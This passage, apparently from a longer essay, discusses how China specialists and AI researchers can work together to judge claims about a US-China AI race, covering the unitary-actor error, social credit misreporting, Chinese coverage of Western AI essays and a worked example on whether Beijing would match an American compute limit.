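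They also disagreed about how much Chinese researchers need. Almost all thought the language was important, but one said that an advanced level wasn't necessary. Historians mainly have to read it, while anthropologists have to speak it. A person who reads only English can learn what other scholars have found but will rarely discover anything new. One scholar regularly used translation software to decide whether a document was worth reading, but still needed background knowledge to notice odd translations. Relying on a research assistant who speaks Chinese has similar limits, because the researcher needs some understanding of the country to choose a good question.

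The word "specialist" also covers two groups. Area scholars learn the language, history and politics of one place and try to understand it on its own terms. Political scientists and sociologists more often treat China as one case of a general question, such as how large countries divide power between the capital and the provinces. One interviewee described their mutual contempt, saying that the second group thinks area scholars have no theory, while area scholars think the second group is obsessed with method and knows nothing about China. Some area scholars write fake methodology sections to get into the right journals. Statistical studies, even those using sophisticated software, can simply reproduce a stereotype in numerical form.

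### The unitary-actor assumption

The most damaging of these errors in discussion of the AI race is the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a country as one mind with one plan. Game theorists make this assumption on purpose to simplify the mathematics, but most other people make it without noticing. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) advises caution with any source that claims "China does X", and adds that even the party-state consists of organizations and people with their own plans.

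The assumption makes separate actions look like a strategy. Suppose a city subsidises a data centre to attract jobs, a company buys chips because it fears a competitor, and a general writes an article to get a larger budget. Someone who attributes all three to "China" will see preparation for a race. Chinese readers can make the same mistake about America. The US government first allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips and later restricted rented computing, which could look like a deliberate plan to someone who did not know that its departments were fighting over the policy.

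In August 2023 the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, told its readers that China had tried to preserve its access to chips by smuggling, by buying chips just below the legal limit and by investing in its own industry. An AI safety researcher wrote in to object. Who, he asked, was this "China", and had it really done all three for the same purpose? With the actors named, the sentence might read like this:

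- Smugglers brought restricted chips into China and sold them to buyers there.
- Chinese internet companies legally bought chips that Nvidia, an American company, had designed to stay just under the limit.
- The central government and local governments put public money into Chinese chipmakers, while Huawei designed AI chips of its own.

The longer wording is much more useful to anyone who has to respond. Catching smugglers takes inspectors, while closing the gap below the limit takes a new definition, which the Commerce Department wrote that October. Nvidia has as much to do with that gap as its customers do. American inspectors can do nothing about Chinese subsidies. The longer wording also leaves open whether officials in Beijing organised the smuggling, tolerated it or knew nothing about it, whereas the original wording implied an answer.

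The researcher also pointed out that the phrase "US-China competition for chips" obscures the competition inside each country. Google worries more about Microsoft's chip supply than about Alibaba's, because Google and Microsoft sell to the same customers.

But he went too far when he wrote that nations were plainly not meaningful players in AI. Someone pointed out in reply that American military and space programmes had been the main early buyers of semiconductors, and that Taiwan's government had recruited TSMC's founder and paid half the company's start-up costs. The US government also has export controls because it cares a great deal whether Google or Alibaba gets more chips. He then narrowed his claim, saying that governments had made some large economic interventions but had not directed the development of AI as they had directed the space race.

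Another reader defended the shorthand, arguing that when people say America leads, they mean that the leading companies pay taxes, hire and obey the law there, and that in a conflict the country could use their technology and deny it to others. That is a fair description of what most people mean, but whether it justifies the shorthand depends on how quickly a government could take over the companies' staff, models and computers. If it could do so in weeks, who owns the laboratory today may not matter much for military planning. Ownership still matters a lot in explaining why a company cut its testing last month, since the company made that decision.

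Treating "China" as a single actor is sometimes accurate enough. When Xi and Biden agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, Xi was able to commit the Chinese state. The assumption is safest where one person can decide and the others have to obey, and it becomes less safe with every ministry, province and company that has a say.

### The social credit score

Western reports about China's social credit system show how widely such an error can spread. In June 2014 the State Council published a plan to build the system by 2020. The plan covered the honesty of officials, companies' tax and safety records, and the enforcement of court judgments. It did not mention giving each citizen an overall score.

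In early 2015 a private company affiliated with Alibaba launched Sesame Credit, a voluntary scheme that combined features of a credit rating and a loyalty card. It gave users a score between 350 and 950, and people with high scores got small privileges, such as renting things without a deposit.

Western writers put the two together, and from 2015 on, many articles claimed that by 2020 the Chinese government would give each citizen a score based on their shopping, friends and political opinions. In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence described the score as part of an "Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

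Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who translates Chinese law, had already explained in 2017 that the national score did not exist, and Foreign Policy and Trivium China later published similar corrections. China did have separate blacklists and local experiments. Courts blacklisted people who had ignored judgments against them, which barred them from buying tickets for planes or fast trains, and a few cities tried points schemes. These measures deserved criticism, so it is also a mistake to conclude that the whole system was a myth.

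An English translation of the plan had been online since 2014, so language was not the main obstacle. Readers needed to know that a State Council outline sets goals and leaves ministries and cities to work out the methods, and that a product from Alibaba's affiliate was not a government programme. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A careless reader could combine the State Council's targets for 2030 with Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence and conclude that China plans to have superintelligence by 2030.

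### What specialists know better

Suppose someone asks whether Chinese regulators will block the release of a powerful open-weight model next year because it is too good at hacking. A specialist knows that the Cyberspace Administration already checks models before release, and that *anquan* may cover hacking, accidents and forbidden opinions at once. Specialists can also tell whether a new draft rule comes from a body able to enforce it, and are more likely than outsiders to notice when censorship is the reason nobody has criticised it. Outsiders regularly get these things wrong, and Tetlock's results give no reason to doubt that specialists know them better.

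Once people know the basic facts, there is little evidence that knowing more about China makes their probability estimates more accurate, but there is good evidence that averaging several people's estimates does. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. A specialist's estimate of "70 percent" should therefore count as one informed estimate among several, while the same person's explanation of what the regulator can legally do deserves much more weight.

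Forecasting studies also help little with the questions that matter most to the claim about the race. Tetlock could score his experts because they forecast public events, such as elections and the fall of governments. Nobody can score a judgement about what Xi fears, because no result is ever announced, and a forecast about a secret project might go unscored for decades. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting leaderboard rankings therefore doesn't qualify someone to judge whether Beijing would stop if Washington did.

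## How non-specialists and China specialists can work together

On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the remark in arguing for talks with Beijing. Nobody can prove the claim right or wrong in advance, but some people are better placed than others to judge each part of it. A China specialist can say what officials in Beijing would probably want, while an AI researcher can say what Chinese laboratories could do and what a pause would have to cover to make any difference.

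### What each side lacks

China specialists mostly need a few technical facts. A training run is the weeks or months in which thousands of chips adjust a model's parameters to fit its data. A government can limit the size of a run, because inspectors could in principle count chips and hours, but it cannot easily limit how capable the resulting model is. Developers also improve a model after its main run, so a cap on the largest runs would slow progress without stopping it.

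China specialists also need to know which AI abilities matter. A Chinese model that could do most of an AI researcher's job, even if the public never used it, would be much stronger evidence about the race to superintelligence than a Chinese chatbot that wins a popularity vote.

Non-specialists more often need to know whom to ask. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a guide to Chinese bodies that do the work of an AI safety institute, recommends different subjects for each, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* sets out in its summary:

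| Institution | What it is | Recommended subject |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | A think tank inside the industry ministry | Testing models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A government-backed research institution | Technical research, testing and international cooperation |
| TC260 | A committee of the national standards body | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance | A policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation |
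| Beijing Academy of AI | A government-backed research institution | International cooperation |

A friendly answer from any of these would not reveal what the party leadership will do. The choice of delegates can matter too. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation to the Geneva talks in 2024. An American engineer who had come to compare testing methods would have been meeting with the wrong people.

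Outsiders can also mistake a scholarly proposal for a government draft. Two groups of Chinese scholars have published complete proposals for an AI law, and one is available in English under the title "Artificial Intelligence Law". The government is working on its own law, which may look quite different.

Specialists disagree on some questions that sound settled, such as whether China's existing rules slow its AI companies. A non-specialist who has read only one side can easily quote its view as fact.

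For most people who already have another profession, finding a colleague who specializes in China is quicker than learning the subject themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a careers guide first published in 2018, estimates that conversational Chinese takes 6 to 18 months of full-time study and that the written language of business takes at least several years.

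### Advice and reading lists

The 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helped start the effective altruism movement, was an early attempt to organise this kind of expertise. The movement uses evidence to look for the most effective ways of doing good, and 80,000 Hours thought it needed 10 to 20 people who knew both China and a global problem such as AI or pandemics. Each would need at least three years studying or living in China, and 30 or more people might have to try this career path to produce that many.

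The guide also advised against promoting effective altruism in China. The first Chinese name for the movement implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, which the government might not like. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. First impressions are hard to correct, and a government blacklisting would be almost impossible to reverse.

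80,000 Hours' newer guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, recommends several careers, including safety research at Chinese companies, policy analysis and translation. It guesses that about 100 people worldwide were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West as of 2021, based on there being fewer than 1,000 people in AI governance and the assumption that less than a tenth of them worked on this. The guide says a typical person on this path will probably have little impact, though a few might have a great deal.

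The main result 80,000 Hours reports is that the field has more people and organisations than in 2018. Its advice may have contributed to this growth, but so did ChatGPT, the British summit and general alarm about AI. The growth also does not show that anyone made a better decision.

The China & Global Priorities Group, an online network for people who work on these questions, ran a six-week discussion course on China and AI in 2023. Some of its members turned the readings into a public list and updated it in 2025, with comments from three outside researchers. The list groups sources by subject, points out possible errors and bias, and identifies texts that beginners should avoid. Its introduction sensibly warns readers who don't know Chinese and have no experience of the country not to form strong views from a few sources.

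*China AI Syllabus* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) is an older list with a similar purpose. Lists like these save time and steer people away from bad sources. It is less clear whether their readers make fewer mistakes. Someone could test this by asking two similar groups the same questions about Chinese policy and giving only one group the list.

### Joint work

Specialists and non-specialists already write together. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that the two governments could usefully discuss. One of the eight authors, Jeffrey Ding, has translated Chinese writing on AI for years. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) combines the impressions of three people who attended the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai with a broader view from Kristy Loke, who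 studies Chinese AI governance at a training programme for AI safety researchers.

DigiChina uses a narrower format: specialists with different interests comment on one document. One comment on the new five-year plan explains its push for public cloud services by citing a CAICT figure that puts China's cloud "utilization rate" at about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. The term could mean the share of cloud capacity in use or the share of cloud potential. A China specialist can find the figure, but someone who runs data centres would be quicker to ask what it measures.

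AI scenarios would benefit from the same treatment, because they contain claims about China that a specialist can check. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China's leaders start taking AGI seriously by mid-2026 and gather the country's AI work around a single company. In reality, the five-year plan by then mentioned AGI only as something to explore, and there was no public sign of a merger. A reviewer could have asked the forecasters which ministry would force rival companies together and how those companies would resist. There has been some contact of this kind. Two of the scenario's authors commented on a draft by several researchers who studied early Chinese reactions to it.

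These projects have produced useful papers, but it is hard to tell whether they changed a policy or made anyone's forecasts more accurate. In a simple trial, some specialists and non-specialists would answer questions in pairs, and others would answer alone.

### Chinese readers of Western essays

Western writers on AI sometimes discuss China as if nobody there would read them. Duff (2026) tested this assumption in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine. Duff is a British diplomat on leave who reads Chinese and once built neural networks for NASA, so he has some training in both Chinese and AI.

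Duff collected 61 items from mainland Chinese media about four essays that expect superintelligence within a few years. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* accounted for 13 of them, and only six were about *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that states could deter each other from building superintelligence. *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei's essay on the dangers of powerful AI, had more than 20 each. He thinks each of these two probably had over a million Chinese readers.

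Eighty-five percent of the items took no position on the essay they described. A neutral summary is better evidence that an editor found an essay interesting than that he agreed with it, though Duff calls the coverage serious and sympathetic. Some of the coverage was warm. AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the Chinese app WeChat, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he wants to keep advanced chips out of China and describes the Communist Party as a threat.

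Many Chinese readers would not have learned about that part. Only 43 percent of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. One financial news service translated almost all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. Duff thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, to avoid trouble or because their readers cared more about technology.

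The numbers have limits because a view may last two seconds, and people who follow AI accounts are not typical of the public, let alone of the government. The 61 items are also not all independent. Several early Chinese write-ups of *AI 2027* gave its length as 76 pages instead of 71, so they had probably copied from each other.

Still, the study gives Western writers a reason to be careful. The originals are freely accessible in China, and anyone there who reads English can see what they say about the race. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a discussion of *AI 2027* drew more than 155,000 views in its first days. Many commenters objected to the portrayal of China as an enemy, and some wanted their own government to take a harder line against the United States. If an American claims, without good evidence, that China is racing to superintelligence, Chinese readers may conclude that America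 is about to race, and some will want China to do the same.

State media can make things worse. A September Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), reported that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. Their view had some support, because Amodei's call for a slowdown did include tighter chip controls. A Western plan that ties safety to keeping China behind is easy to read that way.

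No one has shown that any of this affects Beijing. Duff says only that technology commentators "may have significant influence" on policymakers and on staff at leading companies. He relies partly on Matt Sheehan's research, which suggests that Chinese academics and journalists follow foreign debates and carry ideas from them into regulation. But state-linked bodies took little notice of the four essays. The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. In earlier years, Chinese military writers reacted mainly to Pentagon strategy and White House reports. An essay by a former OpenAI employee is unlikely to matter as much as those or a new chip control.

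Careful wording adds little length. "Alibaba's chief executive says he wants to build superintelligence" is true, and it is only a few words longer than "China is racing to superintelligence".

Chinese censorship may be evidence of how the leadership views AGI. The researchers who studied reactions to *AI 2027* suggested watching whether the authorities begin to block foreign forecasts of AGI or impose one official line on it. Either might mean that the leadership had started to treat AGI as a matter of national security. A non-specialist could check every month which sites still load in China, but a specialist would have to judge why one had stopped loading. Censors may have ignored the early coverage simply because few people read it.

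### Would Beijing match an American limit?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" the industry. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) asked a question that Bessent later answered with a flat no. That question makes a good exercise for a group of China specialists and non-specialists.

The group first has to agree on a question specific enough to answer, such as "If the United States bans training runs above a certain amount of compute for one year, will the Chinese government impose the same limit within six months, and will the leading Chinese companies obey it?" "Would China slow down?" is too vague because it doesn't specify who in China would slow down, by how much or when.

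Chinese experts may support some limits on AI and oppose others. In December 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that the government adviser Gao Wen opposed a general slowdown but accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He might therefore support a rule on AI that improves itself but oppose a cap on compute. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace set by evidence and market forces rather than by "powerful figures with vested interests", in the newspaper's paraphrase. Neither man can decide for Beijing, but both are closer to the decision than any foreigner in the group.

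Next, the group divides the question:

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| How much would the limit slow American laboratories, and could they get round it? | AI researchers |
| What could Chinese laboratories train in a year with the chips they have? | Chip and data-centre analysts |
| Who in Beijing could order a limit, and what would they gain or lose? | Specialists in Chinese politics |
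| Would companies and local governments obey? | Specialists in Chinese regulation |
| How likely is it that a secret training run would come to light? | Arms control and verification experts |
| How bad would it be to fall behind, or to lose control of AI? | AI risk researchers and economists, though the final judgement is political |

AI researchers might begin with ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. It puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' work. Following includes distillation, reading American research, copying proven methods and hiring the same suppliers of training material. The article compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If the leader slows down, the follower can catch up but then loses the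 shelter from the wind.

ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American compute to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. It expects even less harm from rules that make laboratories hold new models back for testing, because Chinese developers would have to wait for those models too. The weak point is the estimate of 13 to 14 months, since nobody can observe how China would progress without following American developers. A leader that holds its models back for six months also has to keep them secret during that time.

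The China specialists have evidence on both sides. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Xi's July speech at the Shanghai conference, which repeated the Politburo's earlier call for early warning and emergency response. The same month, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would show that Beijing is willing to give up some foreign customers for security, but not that it is willing to train smaller models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles, so each estimate should include a date.

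Everyone then writes down a probability and the main reason for it before hearing anyone else's. If the most senior person speaks first, the others tend to drift towards that number. Suppose two China specialists give these answers, which are invented for the example:

| | Beijing orders the limit | Companies obey if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Specialist B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

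Specialists A and B nearly agree about the companies, so adopting B's view of them would raise A's final estimate only from 0.30 to 0.32. Adopting B's view of Beijing would raise it to 0.56. The group should therefore spend its time on what Beijing would order, and write down what would change each specialist's mind. A might name a rule delaying a dangerous Chinese model, and B might name a public rejection by Xi.

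To see whether the disagreement matters, the group can put both estimates into a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's. They value mutual restraint at 10 for the United States, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead and the other values stay the same, restraint is at least as good as racing only if the probability that China holds back is at least 0.5.

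With A's estimate of 0.3, restraint is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3, so the United States should race. With B's estimate of 0.6, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so the United States should hold back. At the average of the two estimates, 0.45, racing is worth slightly more. A report that gave only the average would hide that B's estimate supports restraint.

The payoffs need as much scrutiny as the probabilities. If ChinaTalk is right that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead, holding back alone should be worth more than 0. The calculation also assumes that China is equally likely to hold back whatever America does, yet the specialists estimated what it would do after an American limit. If China would certainly race whenever America did, racing would be worth only 1. These changes alter the probability at which restraint pays:

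| Assumption | Probability needed | A (0.3) | B (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.50 | Race | Hold back |
| Holding back alone is worth 0.5 | 0.33 | Race | Hold back |
| China races whenever America does | 0.33 | Race | Hold back |
| Both changes | 0.20 | Hold back | Hold back |

In the last row, the specialists still disagree about China, but their disagreement no longer affects the advice. An AI researcher might therefore contribute more by working out how much a country would lose by slowing down alone than by offering a third opinion about Xi. None of these numbers is a measurement, and a real government would also have to consider outcomes between full restraint and an all-out race.

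Beijing might be more willing to accept a limit if it could verify that American companies were complying, and verification would also let Washington find out sooner if Chinese companies were not. ChinaFile says that verification problems cast doubt on any agreement, and that critics expect Beijing to use talks mainly to complain about export controls. The group should ask its verification experts for a separate estimate of the level of secrecy instead of letting each member assume one.

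### How collaboration can do harm

When an estimate such as 0.6 appears in a report with a China specialist's name on the cover, readers may take it for a finding of China studies, even though it was one person's guess about a decision that nobody has made. The specialist's name can also give a chapter about chips more authority than it deserves. It helps to say beside each estimate who made it and what that person knows. After a successful project, journalists may ask the AI researcher about Taiwan, and the researcher should be willing to refer them to someone else.

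Chinese colleagues may run greater risks than foreign ones. Suppose a scientist in Beijing says privately that China should accept a training limit. If an American paper quotes him the same week state media call such limits a containment plot, he could lose his post or worse. Even thanking him in the acknowledgements can reveal a conversation he wanted to keep private. Foreign researchers should rely on published texts where they can and let Chinese contacts decide whether and how they are named. Scholars who work on China disagree about how clear the political limits are, so a foreigner can easily misjudge whether a remark is harmless.

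This work carries risks outside China as well. 80,000 Hours warns that time in China or close contact with Chinese citizens may make it harder to get an American security clearance, and that researchers with Chinese backgrounds face more scrutiny in the United States. In 2021 Beijing sanctioned MERICS, a leading European think tank on China. 80,000 Hours also advises against acting alone, because one person's clumsy approach to a Chinese official or laboratory could end access for everyone else.

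A final risk is that organisers will choose specialists who already agree with them, as the organisers of Team B did. The temptation exists on every side of this debate. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has *US-China AI Governance Fellows* and has called for a ban on superintelligence, while a chip company that wanted to sell to China could find experts who think export controls have failed. Organisers can guard against this by choosing people for their knowledge before asking for their conclusions, inviting at least one person they expect to disagree with them, and publishing every estimate.

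Working with China specialists will become harder if there are fewer of them. The US-China Education Trust's *USCET 2025 Expert Working Group* is looking for ways to reverse a sharp fall in the number of American graduate students who study and do research in China. It attributes the fall to security concerns, politics and lack of money. If there are few specialists, the same people will advise one project after another, and those projects may all reach the same conclusion about Beijing because they asked the same person.
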